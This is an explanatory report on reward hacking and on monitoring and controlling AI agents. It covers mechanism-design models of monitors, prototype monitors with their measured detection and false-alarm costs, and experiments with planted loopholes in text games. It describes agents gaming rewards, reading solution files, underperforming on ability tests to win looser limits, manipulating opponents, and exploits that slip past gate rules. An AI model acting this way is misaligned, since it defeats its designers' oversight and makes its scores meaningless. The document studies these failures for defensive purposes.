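Changing the scoring also has limits, and Joar Skalse and co-authors proved a theorem about them in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). In their terms, the true reward measures what the designer wants, and a proxy is the reward the agent gets. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another could raise the agent's expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

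The theorem applies to Markov decision processes, environments where the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. It assumes that the available policies contain an open set, meaning that for at least one policy, all sufficiently small variations of it are also available, and that the true reward favours some available policies over others. An unhackable proxy must then either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same expected reward, in which case the agent learns nothing from it.

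The reason is that the expected reward in these environments is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If two weighted sums rank policies differently, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each solved game, and the proxy also gives 0.01 for each near miss. A policy change that produces, on average, 0.001 fewer solves and 0.2 more near misses per game raises the proxy reward by 0.001 and lowers the true reward by 0.001.

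The theorem proves that a harmful change exists. It doesn't show that training will find it or that the harm will be large, and in this example the loss is one solved game in a thousand. The theorem also depends on the assumption about small variations. Skalse and co-authors showed that an imperfect but informative proxy can be unhackable if there are only finitely many policies and at least two of them behave differently. For example, the proxy might rate the worst two policies as equally bad and otherwise agree with the true reward. But a neural network's probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so a designer can't usually count on a short list of policies.

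A designer who can't write down exactly what he wants therefore has to restrict what the agent can do, or watch what it does. Restriction helps if it removes the moves whose score doesn't match what the designer wants. Deleting the answer file doesn't fix the points trick, and the theorem applies again to the smaller game that remains. The theorem also covers a reward that includes penalties from a monitor, as long as the combined reward still has the form the theorem assumes. The score minus the penalties is another proxy, and it is safe from hacking only if the monitor corrects every mismatch.

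### Contracts for agents with unknown actions

Employers have a similar problem, because they seldom know every way an employee could do a job. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015), the economist Gabriel Carroll considered an employer who knows only some of the actions an employee could take. The employer wants the contract that guarantees the highest profit, whatever the other possible actions are. Carroll showed that the best contract pays the employee a fixed share of the output.

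Suppose a known action produces 100 on average and costs the agent 25 in effort. If the principal pays the agent half of the output, the agent expects to gain 50 − 25 = 25 from this action. It will switch to an unknown action only if it expects to gain at least as much. Since the cost of effort can't be negative, the unknown action must then produce at least 50 on average. The principal keeps half, so he is guaranteed an expected profit of at least 25, even though he doesn't know what else the agent could do. A fixed bonus for reaching a target would not give him this guarantee, because the agent might find a low-effort way to reach the target that produces little else.

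Carroll's model assumes that payments to the agent can't be negative and that both sides care only about averages. For AI agents, a more worrying assumption is that the output the contract rewards is what the principal actually wants. Because of it, Carroll's guarantee covers unknown ways of producing the output but not unknown ways of faking it. The assumption holds for the mine owner in Rauba and colleagues' example, whose miner can't fake gold. In the word game, though, the designer sees only the points, and an agent that gets half of them has just as much reason to enter near misses as one that gets them all.

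### Agents that can hide what they can do

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a preliminary draft dated 2 September, develops a broader theory for AI agents. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules under which people with private information and their own aims still produce a good outcome. In this theory, the designer doesn't know what the agent wants or can do.

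An agent's type consists of the actions it can take, its preferences, its beliefs about the world, and the information it will receive before acting. The designer knows only how likely each type is. He commits to a scheme in which the agent first reports its type, then receives a recommended plan and a schedule of rewards, and finally acts. A reward of minus infinity stands for a prohibition. Test scores and a record of past behaviour also count as reports. The scheme has to discourage an agent from misreporting its type and then also ignoring the recommendation.

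An agent can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but it can't fake one, because it can't pass a test that is beyond it. Bergemann and colleagues use this to prove a version of the revelation principle, a standard result in economics. If a designer can achieve an outcome with some scheme, he can also achieve it with one that gives every type of agent a reason to report truthfully and follow the scheme's recommendation. The designer can therefore limit his search to schemes of this kind, without assuming that agents are honest by nature.

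The examples use a simple task. The right action is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which the agent learns and the designer doesn't. The agent prefers an action that is higher than the right one by an amount b, its bias. The designer's loss is the square of the difference between the action taken and the right one. The designer can set an upper limit on the action, which might represent a limit on spending or tool use. If the designer knew the bias and it was at most 0.5, he would set the limit at 1 − b.

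Suppose a weak agent has a bias of 0.1 and can't take actions above 0.8, while a strong one has a bias of 0.4 and can take any action. The designer would like to leave the weak agent alone and limit the strong one to 0.6. But if the designer bases the limit on a test, the strong agent will deliberately fail it to get the weak agent's looser limit of 0.8. This is the same incentive to underperform as in Tian's model. If the two types are equally likely, the designer does best by ignoring the test and setting one limit of about 0.71 for both.

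If the biases are reversed, testing works perfectly. The strong agent gets a limit of 0.9 and has no reason to hide its ability, while the weak one gets a limit of 0.6 and can't pass the test for a higher one. Whether to base permissions on ability tests therefore depends on whether more capable agents are better or worse aligned, which we can't determine from the theory.

### Average bias and certainty about it

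Bergemann and colleagues also ask how valuable it is to understand an agent. They define interpretability as how certain the designer is about the agent's bias, measured by the variance σ² of his beliefs about it (lower variance means more certainty). Interpretability differs from legibility, since an agent could leave very clear traces and still have a bias that its designer can't predict.

If the agent is free to do as it likes, the designer's expected loss is m² + σ², where m is the average bias. He can do better by setting a limit. As long as no possible bias exceeds the limit, the best choice is

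1 − √(m² + σ²).

An agent whose bias is either 0.2 or 0.4, with equal probability, gets a limit of about 0.68. An agent whose bias is either 0 or about 0.45, also with equal probability, gets the same limit, because m² + σ² is 0.1 for both. Without a limit, the designer would lose 0.1 with either agent. With the limit, the designer loses about 0.055 with the first agent and 0.049 with the second, whose bias is lower on average but less certain.

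When the designer chooses a limit, a lower average bias can substitute for more certainty about the bias, and vice versa. But each also makes the other more valuable, because a well-aligned agent gets a looser limit, so there is more to gain from being sure about it. With σ at 0.05, a small reduction in variance is worth about seven times as much for an agent with an average bias of 0.1 as for one with an average bias of 0.3. For a badly biased agent, more certainty can even make things slightly worse, because uncertainty leaves some chance that the agent has a low bias and makes good use of its freedom, while the limit contains the damage if its bias is high.

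In the model, control also affects which agent a designer chooses to build. One example assumes that training can lower the average bias only by making the remaining bias harder to predict. A designer who can't limit the agent picks a method that leaves an average bias of about 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.11, while one who can set the best limit accepts a standard deviation of 0.20 to lower the average to 0.28. Good controls may therefore lead developers to accept agents whose bias is harder to predict. The figures come from an invented trade-off, and nobody has measured the real one.

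### A weak monitor in charge of a strong agent

In one example from Bergemann and colleagues, which is close to the monitors that developers build, a weak monitor supervises a strong agent. The monitor can't do the task and doesn't know the right action, but it can see the agent's bias, perhaps by reading its chain of thought. The monitor also has its own bias, w, and the designer has to decide how much power to give the monitor.

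Under the simplest arrangement, permissions, the monitor either lets the agent act freely or replaces its action with a default of 0.5. Under delegation, the monitor chooses a set of allowed actions, usually by setting an upper or lower limit. Under rewards, the monitor sets the agent's reward schedule, so it can cancel the agent's bias completely and steer the agent towards its own preferred action, which is off by w.

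With w = 0.1, the designer's expected losses are as follows.

| Bias of the strong agent | Permissions | Delegation | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.010 |

A powerful monitor is valuable when the agent is badly biased, but it introduces its own bias when the agent has none. Suppose the agent's bias is either 0.3 or zero. The designer does best with permissions if the chance of 0.3 is below about 9 percent, with delegation if it is between 9 and 12 percent, and with rewards if it is higher. More bias in the monitor is a reason to give it less power. The monitor always gains from having more power, so the designer can't rely on its preference when deciding how much to give it.

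Bergemann and colleagues then construct an arrangement that removes the loss entirely, even if the designer knows only an upper bound on the monitor's bias. The monitor must pick from a menu of reward schedules, one for each possible bias of the agent. The schedule for the agent's true bias cancels that bias exactly, while any other gives the agent an incentive, in some situations, to take an extreme action that is very bad for the monitor. A monitor that picks a wrong schedule to shift the agent slightly towards its own preference therefore loses more than it gains.

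This works against a monitor that lies, but a monitor that makes honest mistakes could trigger the same extreme actions. If it underestimates the agent's bias by 0.05, the agent takes the extreme action whenever the right action is above 0.95, which is 5 percent of the time. The model rules this out by assuming that the monitor observes the bias exactly. A real monitor that reads reasoning text has to estimate the bias, and large errors would be more likely when the agent's reasoning is hard to follow.

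Two other examples use agents to discipline each other. In one, the designer scores each agent's report by how well it fits the others' reports. This can bring about any outcome the agents can produce if different types of agent have different beliefs about the others, the designer knows those beliefs, and rewards can be as large as he likes. In the other example, the rewards of two agents depend on the difference between their actions. Their biases pull in opposite directions and the designer knows exactly how they are related, so the difference reveals both biases. He can then bring both actions as close as he likes to the right one. This would no longer work if the biases could vary independently. In general, Bergemann and colleagues show only that good behaviour is one equilibrium of a scheme, and they leave ruling out others, including collusion, to later work.

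### What the designer still has to know

The general theory assumes that the agent chooses from "a known finite universe" of actions. The designer knows the full list but needn't know which actions a particular agent can take. He also needs a value for each action in each state of the world, probabilities for the possible types, and a way to measure what the agent did so that he can attach rewards to it. He must also keep to the scheme once he has announced it.

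Bergemann and colleagues partly address the problem of unanticipated loopholes missing from the list by allowing an "action" to be an entire sequence of steps. In the word game, the list could contain every possible sequence of commands up to a certain length. It would then include starting a second copy of the game, even though the designer had never thought of it. He could also prohibit every sequence except those he recommends, so in principle he could block the second copy without recognising it.

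In practice, this is a permitted list, and it also blocks the dictionary search. To allow one and prohibit the other, the designer has to tell them apart and know that he values them differently. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that rewards can depend only on what the evaluator can identify, and that a coarse measure misses some differences that matter. If the monitor records only "ran a program", both sequences get the same reward, and the scheme cannot detect the loophole even though the model includes it among the possible actions.

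Other loopholes go unnoticed because a listed action has an effect that the model leaves out. The evolved oscillator that turned out to be a radio receiver used only permitted parts and connections. A designer could have listed every possible circuit without expecting one to act as a radio, and would then have rewarded this circuit for its steady output.

The results therefore hold for agents with unknown abilities and aims, provided the designer has described the game correctly. They don't cover cases where the implemented game differs from the designed one without the designer knowing. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that later work should make such schemes robust to what agents can do, in the spirit of Carroll.

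They also note that their model is static, whereas a real designer might change the scheme after seeing what the agent does. The economics blog Knowledge Problem takes up this point and argues that AI governance needs feedback and someone with the authority to revise the rules. Its example is a year-long trial on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State, in which more than a hundred households bid for electricity in a market that set a new price every few minutes. When demand approached the capacity of the local grid, the price rose and demand fell. Peak demand dropped by 15 to 17 percent.

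The comparison supports the case for revising rules, but the electricity market metered the quantity it needed to control, so every excess showed up in the price. The designer of an agent's task often has no such measurement. A loophole that nobody has noticed produces no similar signal, and in the word game it may just look like a high score.

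## Prototype monitors: how they are built and what they cost to run

A monitor can be useful without enforcing every rule if it catches enough exploits at a price the designer will pay. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and companies built several monitors for language-model agents and published figures on what the monitors caught and cost. The figures are hard to compare because the teams tested for different violations and counted costs differently.

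### One action, from capture to response

If the agent in the word game issued a command to start a second copy of the game, the monitor described in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) would examine the command before it ran.

First, the software around the agent captures the command. The monitor's log already contains the agent's earlier commands and their outcomes, its reasoning and plans, and its exchanges with other programs. The log is in a separate environment where the agent cannot read or change past entries.

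A gate, which is a set of simple rules, then compares the command with known patterns. Some rules check only the pending action, for example for certain words in a shell command. Others check for a sequence of actions, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. If no rule fires, the command runs and no model examines it.

If a rule fires, a second language model, the auditor, reads the agent's recent entries, the task description and the rules that fired. It labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious and cites the entries that support its verdict. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the monitor flags the agent, blocks the command, shuts the agent down and keeps the explanation as an incident report.

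The monitor could fail to flag the second copy of the game for two reasons. The gate might have no rule about starting programs, so the auditor would never receive the command. Or the auditor might receive it but classify it as harmless, because the task description doesn't mention second copies.

A monitor can block a flagged action and let the agent continue. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software hands over to a person. A false alarm therefore leads to a retry instead of ending the task. But an agent that tries to use a loophole also loses almost nothing when the monitor blocks it.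 Its penalty F in the deterrence condition is close to zero, so this kind of monitor has to block exploits because it can't deter them.

### Checking before the action or afterwards

Simple rules can check an action before it runs with very little delay. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a firewall that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they reach the tool. It added 8.3 milliseconds to a typical call and 23 milliseconds to the slowest one in a hundred, while a language model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to produce its next step. The firewall wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. A language model used as an auditor takes longer because it must first read the agent's recent history.

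Checking an action before the agent takes it causes a delay, but it can prevent damage that a review the next morning could only help people repair, such as a deleted database or a published password. Waiting for a later review is less of a problem in the word game, where the designer can still void the score unless he has already used it to train the agent.

Someone who reviews a run after it ends can see how it turned out. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on agents' records, lists side effects among the things a reviewer can inspect only after execution. In the word game, a single near miss is a reasonable guess, so a reviewer can detect the points trick only from a series of them. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, consider real-time monitoring most suitable for breaches of clear rules, such as limits on which tools an agent may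 use, because the monitor has to decide at once. Investigators can search logs for conduct that nobody anticipated and use what they find to improve the real-time rules.

Anthropic decides which actions to check partly by whether people can undo them. Claude Code can read and search files without a check, because doing so changes nothing. It can also edit files in the project folder without one, because version control lets the user review the changes. The model examines all other actions, including shell commands and web requests. This division makes sense for a monitor that guards against damage, but it would fail in the word game, where the agent can cheat just by reading a file.

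OpenAI reviews its internal coding agents' actions after the fact. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company's monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months, and that a faster version might eventually check actions before the agents take them.

### Several small auditors

A monitor can also read the log while the agent keeps working. In *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025), the designer writes a structured file that lists the goal, the forbidden actions and the conditions that call for extra checks. Each tool call produces a signed receipt. Small auditors read the receipts, apply the rules in the file, run a classifier trained on examples of good and bad conduct, and compare the agent's explanations and actions with the stated goal. If the combined score from these checks falls too low, the system can require a justification from the agent, pause it or cut off its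 tools.

Gupta uses several auditors so that one can catch what another misses. If three auditors each missed half of all exploits, only an eighth would get past all three if their misses were independent, but half would if they all missed the same ones. Using more auditors can also increase false alarms. Three independent auditors that each flagged 5 percent of honest runs would together flag about 14 percent, if a single flag were enough. Gupta tested the system with no auditors but did not remove them one at a time, so the results don't show whether using a mixture of auditors helps.

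Across 150 test episodes, the system took an average of 11.9 seconds to detect a violation, compared with 21.8 seconds for a simpler log monitor. Gupta's table gives another 9.2 seconds to stop the violation and a false-alarm rate of 9 percent, while the text gives about six seconds and under 7 percent. On the table's figures, an agent that acts every two seconds would complete about ten more actions before the system stopped it. Gupta doesn't give a detection rate or list the violations, so readers can't tell whether any of them was new to the auditors.

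### Records that prove permission

A monitor that relies on a log is only as reliable as the log. Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers can't tamper with theirs. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes a system designed to reveal tampering and to prove that the agent had permission for each step.

The system separates planning, permission, execution and recording. The agent can only propose an action. A gateway checks the proposal against a contract, which states what the agent may do and for how long, and signs its decision. Another component, the only one with the credentials to change anything, carries out the permitted action. A recorder signs an entry for the step before the change takes effect. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry (a short code computed from its contents), so the hashes no longer match if anyone alters, deletes or reorders entries.

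A validator then accepts the run only if it began under a valid contract, the gateway permitted every change, nothing changed after a refusal, the chain is intact, and the recorded inputs match those stored for replay. In one of Rhodes and Kang's examples, an agent has permission to look up share prices. If it tries to place an order, the gateway refuses, and any trade recorded after the refusal makes the run invalid.

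The prototype ran on a single computer and added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. That lengthened a minimal run by 66 percent but a batch of 50 parallel runs by 4.4 percent. The entries for a run of eight events take up about 1.1 kilobytes when compressed. Replaying the run also requires the tool outputs and documents the agent read, which Rhodes and Kang estimate may take up ten to a hundred times as much space.

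Rhodes and Kang tested two kinds of attack, with 10,000 trials each. In one, a component made changes without going through the gateway. In the other, somebody replaced, reordered or deleted entries. The validator rejected every attack and accepted every untouched run. Its rules define the records these attacks produce as invalid, and Rhodes and Kang say it rejects them "by construction", so the test confirms only that the mechanism works as designed.

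Even a perfect proof shows only that the agent stayed within its contract. A contract for the word game has to permit guesses, so the system would certify the points trick. If the contract also permitted running programs, the system would certify the second copy too. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that if a contract authorises harmful actions, the system will produce valid proofs of harmful runs. To detect loopholes, a designer still needs someone or something to judge how the agent used its permissions.

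### A cheap gate in front of an expensive auditor

Having a language model judge every action uses a lot of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, and developers usually pay by the token. Zhang and colleagues designed their gate to reduce this cost. They tested it on recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe. The harm in these runs came from malicious requests or from careless work on innocent ones.

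Zhang and colleagues had the model that served as auditor write the gate's rules as well. It started with one broad rule, looked at harmful runs that the monitor had missed and honest ones it had flagged, and revised both the rules and the auditor's instructions. They kept a revision only if it improved the following score:

detection rate − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (token cost ÷ initial token cost).

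After five rounds, they froze the monitor and tried it on 149 runs of tasks that it hadn't seen.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor examines every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate and auditor, before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate and auditor, after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

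The tuned gate saved 69 percent of the tokens and caught 59 of the 81 harmful runs, compared with 66 when the auditor examined everything. False alarms fell from eight to four among the 68 safe runs, a rate of 5.9 percent. But on a separate set of 33 safe runs, the tuned monitor flagged eight, or 24 percent, so its false-alarm rate in use could be much higher.

The detection rate also needs correcting, because Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as detections. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and its provider's safeguards sometimes refused to process records with harmful content. Of the 59 detections, 14 depend on a refusal alone, and without them the rate could be as low as 55.6 percent. Stopping an agent after a refusal is a sensible precaution, but refusals wouldn't help to catch an agent that enters near misses in a word game, because it produces nothing that looks dangerous.

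Zhang and colleagues also report that their monitor flagged every attack and saved more than 80 percent of audit tokens in two simulated systems. In one, an outsider tries to talk an agent into revealing the key to a vault. In the other, a compromised agent tries to get a second agent to destroy a data store by describing the command as routine maintenance. Each system was tested with only ten attacks and ten harmless runs, and a monitor that missed a quarter of such attacks would still catch all ten about 6 percent of the time. During the harmless runs, the gate fired once in the first system and never in the second, so the savings would be smaller for agents whose honest work often involves sensitive operations.

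The benchmark's test tasks were new to the monitor but came from the same collection as the tuning tasks. We can learn more about unanticipated loopholes from the monitor's mistakes. In ten harmful runs, the agent was caught when the auditor examined every action but not when the auditor worked behind the gate. In five of these, the gate let the decisive action through without sending it to the auditor. It had no rule for a software upgrade, a certain Python call or a final report, and it missed two browser clicks. The gate is a list of known patterns, and the auditor can't recognise a new exploit unless the gate passes it on.

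Anthropic's auto mode uses a model for both stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking, and the second reasons at length about the actions the first flags. Adding the second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 percent on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, but raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 percent on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

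The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they exclude any that nobody noticed. They also weren't new to the monitor, because Anthropic had used them to tune its first stage. A miss rate of 17 percent is more serious when an agent can retry. If each attempt had an independent 17 percent chance of getting through, an agent that tried three times would get through at least once about 43 percent of the time. Real attempts are probably too similar to be independent, which would lower this figure.

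### One summary for many rules

A designer who notices a loophole may want to know whether agents have already been using it. A model could reread every stored run, but the designer would have to pay for this again with each new rule. In *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026), one model, the writer, reads each run once and produces a short factual account called a ledger. For each new rule, a second model, the reader, checks the ledger for violations without seeing the original run.

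The ledger method was tried on 900 runs from three benchmarks. One was SHADE-Arena, in which some agents secretly carry out a harmful task alongside the assigned one. Rereading a SHADE-Arena run takes about 30,000 tokens per rule. Writing a ledger and checking it against one rule takes 34,000, but each further rule adds only about 2,100, so the ledger uses fewer tokens from the second rule on. For eight rules, it takes 45,000 to 50,000 tokens instead of 240,000. It saves this much only if the rules arrive separately. In a test with ten rules in a single prompt, rereading was about as accurate as the ledger and used about as many tokens.

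Nagarajan and colleagues measure accuracy as the chance that the reader rates a run that broke the rule as more suspicious than one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. On rules that combine several facts, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned, the reader scored 0.777 with the ledger and 0.706 when it reread the whole run instead. A larger model scored 0.713. With false alarms held to at most 10 percent, the reader caught 60 percent of these violations with the ledger and 6 percent when rereading the run, while the larger model caught 45 percent. Accuracy fell when the reader got the full log as well as the ledger, which suggests that the shorter text helps.

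Summaries also lose evidence. In a check of 611 actions, the ledgers kept the recipient, amount or file together with the action 71 percent of the time. A more rigid ledger combined ten purchases into one line and lost an amount that a spending rule depended on. Rereading was clearly better when the evidence was in long files and command outputs, scoring 0.896 against the ledger's 0.770. Ledgers also did worse on rules about the content of messages, and they caused false alarms when they omitted whether the agent or the customer had done something.

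Most of the violations were simple forbidden acts, such as deleting a file or making a purchase. The writer was never given the rules, but the reader was always told what to look for. The method can therefore help a designer trace a loophole that somebody has already noticed, as long as the writer recorded the relevant facts. If the writer left out the second copy of the word game, no later check of the ledger would find it. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend keeping the original runs for this reason. They didn't test agents that try to make the writer leave things out.

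### What false alarms cost

Somebody has to review the flags, and when exploits are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the monitor seems accurate. Suppose agents play 100,000 games and exploit a loophole in 500 of them. A monitor checks every game, catching 90 percent of the exploits and wrongly flagging 5 percent of the honest games. It flags 450 exploits and 4,975 honest games, so only about 8 percent of its flags are right. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of the honest games, or about 100, then 82 percent of its flags would be right.

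The table below assumes that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each flag. The last two rows apply the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured to the same 100,000 games.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Exploits flagged | Honest games flagged | Correct flags | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 450 | 4,975 | 8% | 904 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 450 | 100 | 82% | 92 |
| 81.5% (every action audited) | 11.8% | 408 | 11,741 | 3% | 2,025 |
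| 72.8% (tuned gate) | 5.9% | 364 | 5,871 | 6% | 1,039 |

Each exploit found takes two hours of review at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, and about 12 minutes at 0.1 percent. On Zhang and colleagues' figures, the gate would save 3.3 billion tokens and almost 1,000 hours of review, but miss about 43 more exploits.

A ten-minute review is realistic only if the monitor points to the suspicious action. A typical SHADE-Arena run has about 28,000 tokens, or very roughly 21,000 words, which would take well over an hour to read at 250 words a minute. If all 5,425 flagged runs in the first row were that long, reading them would take about 7,500 hours.

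For tuning, Zhang and colleagues used a score that gives equal weight to a percentage point of detection and a percentage point of false alarms. That may be reasonable for their test set, in which more than half of the runs were harmful. In the 100,000 games, however, one more point of detection catches five more exploits, while one more point of false alarms adds 995 flags. A designer who expects few exploits should give false alarms much more weight.

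A second stage can remove many of the false alarms. In Anthropic's test, it kept about 5 percent of the first stage's false alarms and 89 percent of its correct detections. If the same proportions held for the monitor in the first row, about 400 correct flags and 234 false ones would remain, which together would take 106 hours to review.

Published false-alarm rates may also use different units. Anthropic's 0.4 percent is per action, whereas Zhang and colleagues report rates per run. If the model checks 50 actions in an honest run, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰, or about 18 percent.

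The designer could instead review a random fifth of the flags in the first row, which would take 181 hours. But the chance of catching any one exploit would then fall to 0.18, too low to deter an agent that gains 1 from an exploit and loses 4 when caught.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the coding agent and approved or refused its requests to run commands. In each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

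Anthropic ran this study on its own product. The testers were trying to get coding work done, and a person whose job is to review flags would probably pay more attention. But a reviewer who has just dismissed 20 false alarms is in a similar position to a tester who has just approved 50 harmless commands, so a high false-alarm rate may lower the whole system's detection rate.

OpenAI's monitor seems to produce few alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests, among the tens of millions of runs. If each took ten minutes to review, all of them would take about 170 hours. The low count could mean that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed a lot.

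### Records that are easy to check

The cost of running a check depends a good deal on how clearly the record shows what the agent did. The two clicks that got past Zhang and colleagues' gate were recorded only by the number of the element on the page, without the text of the button, so no rule could have identified what the agent had clicked. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that the value of monitors that use formal rules depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rules can express.

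Giving the agent typed actions, each with a name and a few fixed fields, can make records easier to read. In the word game, these could be the three permitted moves, and a short program could check every one. Nagarajan and colleagues found that where logs recorded the details of each tool call, a script that simply listed those details scored 0.963 on rules about single actions, compared with 0.938 for the ledger. The ledger's writer lacked some of these details in half of the runs. The script was also the cheapest method, but on rules that combined several actions it scored 0.496, no better than guessing.

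Like any permitted list, typed actions block some honest work, including the dictionary search. Adding an action called "run a program" would allow the search but would again make the record hard to check. Users of Claude Code often make this choice for convenience. In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed any Python program. Auto mode sets such rules aside because they would let the agent's riskiest commands skip the check.

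Fixed channels involve a similar trade-off. In Rhodes and Kang's design, every change has to pass through the gateway, so there is only one place to check. But the agent can't use a website or program that nobody has connected to the gateway, even for honest work. If it gets a password that works without the gateway, the record no longer covers everything it does.

Showing the monitor more of the record doesn't always help. Anthropic hides the agent's messages and tool outputs from the model that checks its actions, partly because the agent might persuade the model to make a bad decision. Including them made the model worse at catching actions that went too far. When the model saw only the agent's tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Zhang and colleagues give their auditor the agent's reasoning text, which helps only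 as long as the agent writes its reasoning readably and honestly.

During long runs, software often condenses an agent's history to save space. If the condensed version leaves out the ban on opening the answer file, the agent may open the file without knowing it is forbidden. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording what happens each time the history is condensed, so that a monitor can check whether the new version still contains the rules. The check requires a model call, and nobody has yet measured what it costs or how often it catches a real failure.

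### Whose data the monitor reads

A monitor that reads an agent's log also reads information about the agent's users, including their emails, files and purchases. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents take over many everyday activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. They warn that governments or companies could use this information for unjustified surveillance.

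Checking actions in real time can reduce this exposure, because the monitor doesn't have to store what it reads. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes abusive messages without keeping a copy of the conversation. Some cloud providers already offer business customers language models without permanent logs, while still monitoring for abuse. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. Without permanent logs, however, a designer who learns of a loophole months later can't check earlier runs for it.

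Storing less detail also limits what investigators can look for later. Gupta's receipts contain hashes of each tool's inputs and outputs, not the contents. An investigator who has a copy of a file can check whether it matches the receipt, but can't search the receipts for kinds of cheating nobody had thought of. Ledgers can be searched, but Nagarajan and colleagues note that they contain personal data and need the same access controls as the original runs.

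Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both how many records a person can see and how much each one reveals. An analyst might see only totals, a reviewer might see flagged runs without names, and an investigator might have to justify a request for the full log. Removing names can also remove evidence. For example, to tell whether the agent emailed somebody the user never mentioned, the reviewer has to compare the addresses, or at least consistent substitutes for them.

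## Detection experiments with known loopholes

Anthropic's test of auto mode could only count violations that somebody had noticed. Researchers can avoid this limit by planting loopholes themselves and having software record every use.

### Text games with planted loopholes

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* puts a layer of software, called a wrapper, between the agent and each TextArena game, so every move passes through it. The agent can make the game's usual moves and also use a mock file system, where it can list folders and read, write, move, encrypt and decrypt files.

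For each planted loophole, the researchers write a function h that takes the agent's current observation and next action. It returns 1 if the action uses the loophole, for example by reading the solution file, and 0 otherwise. No person or model has to judge the action, so a plausible excuse from the agent doesn't affect the result.

Two of the four types of loophole, the solution file and the bugs in source code that the agent can read, apply to single-player games. Wordle, for example, accepts words of fewer than five letters and fills in the missing letters from the secret word, so an agent that enters a single letter learns the other four.

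In two-player games, the agent can read a file containing its opponent's instructions. It can also write to a second file, and the game adds that file's text to what the opponent sees each turn. In one bargaining game, Gemini 3.1 Pro planned to use the second file to order its opponent to accept any offer, even one that gave the opponent nothing.

The researchers tested 12 models on 21 games. Each model had five runs per game. In each run, the agent played the game three times in a row and kept its memory of the earlier plays. The hack rate is the share of runs in which the agent used a planted loophole at least once.

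| Loophole | Average hack rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution file | 12.7% | 0% (three models) | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Bug in the game | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% (five models) | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
| Writing to the opponent | 3.8% | 0% (seven models) | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Average of the four | 17.2% | 8.5% (GPT-5.4) | 28.5% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |

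A run counts as hacked if the model uses a loophole even once, so an average of 17.2 percent of runs could mean between 5.7 and 17.2 percent of games. A model's use of one loophole is also a poor predictor of its use of another. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited a bug in seven of 25 runs (28 percent). With so few runs, the figures for single models are rough.

Further experiments with five of the models changed one condition at a time. Agents generally cheated more as the games got harder, for example when they had two guesses in Wordle instead of six. They cheated less when the solution file was harder to find. Two models read the file every time the instructions gave its location and never when they had to look for it.

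Explicitly forbidding hacks and unintended behaviour lowered the hack rate of all five models but did not eliminate cheating. Telling an agent that another model would replace it if it lost had little effect, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated less under this threat.

Memory of earlier games considerably affected how often agents cheated. Three models each played 20 runs of ten consecutive Wordle games. They often needed several games to find the solution file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* calls this "addictive", though an agent that remembers where the file is simply has less work to do the next time. Either way, a single-game test will underestimate how often agents cheat over a longer run.

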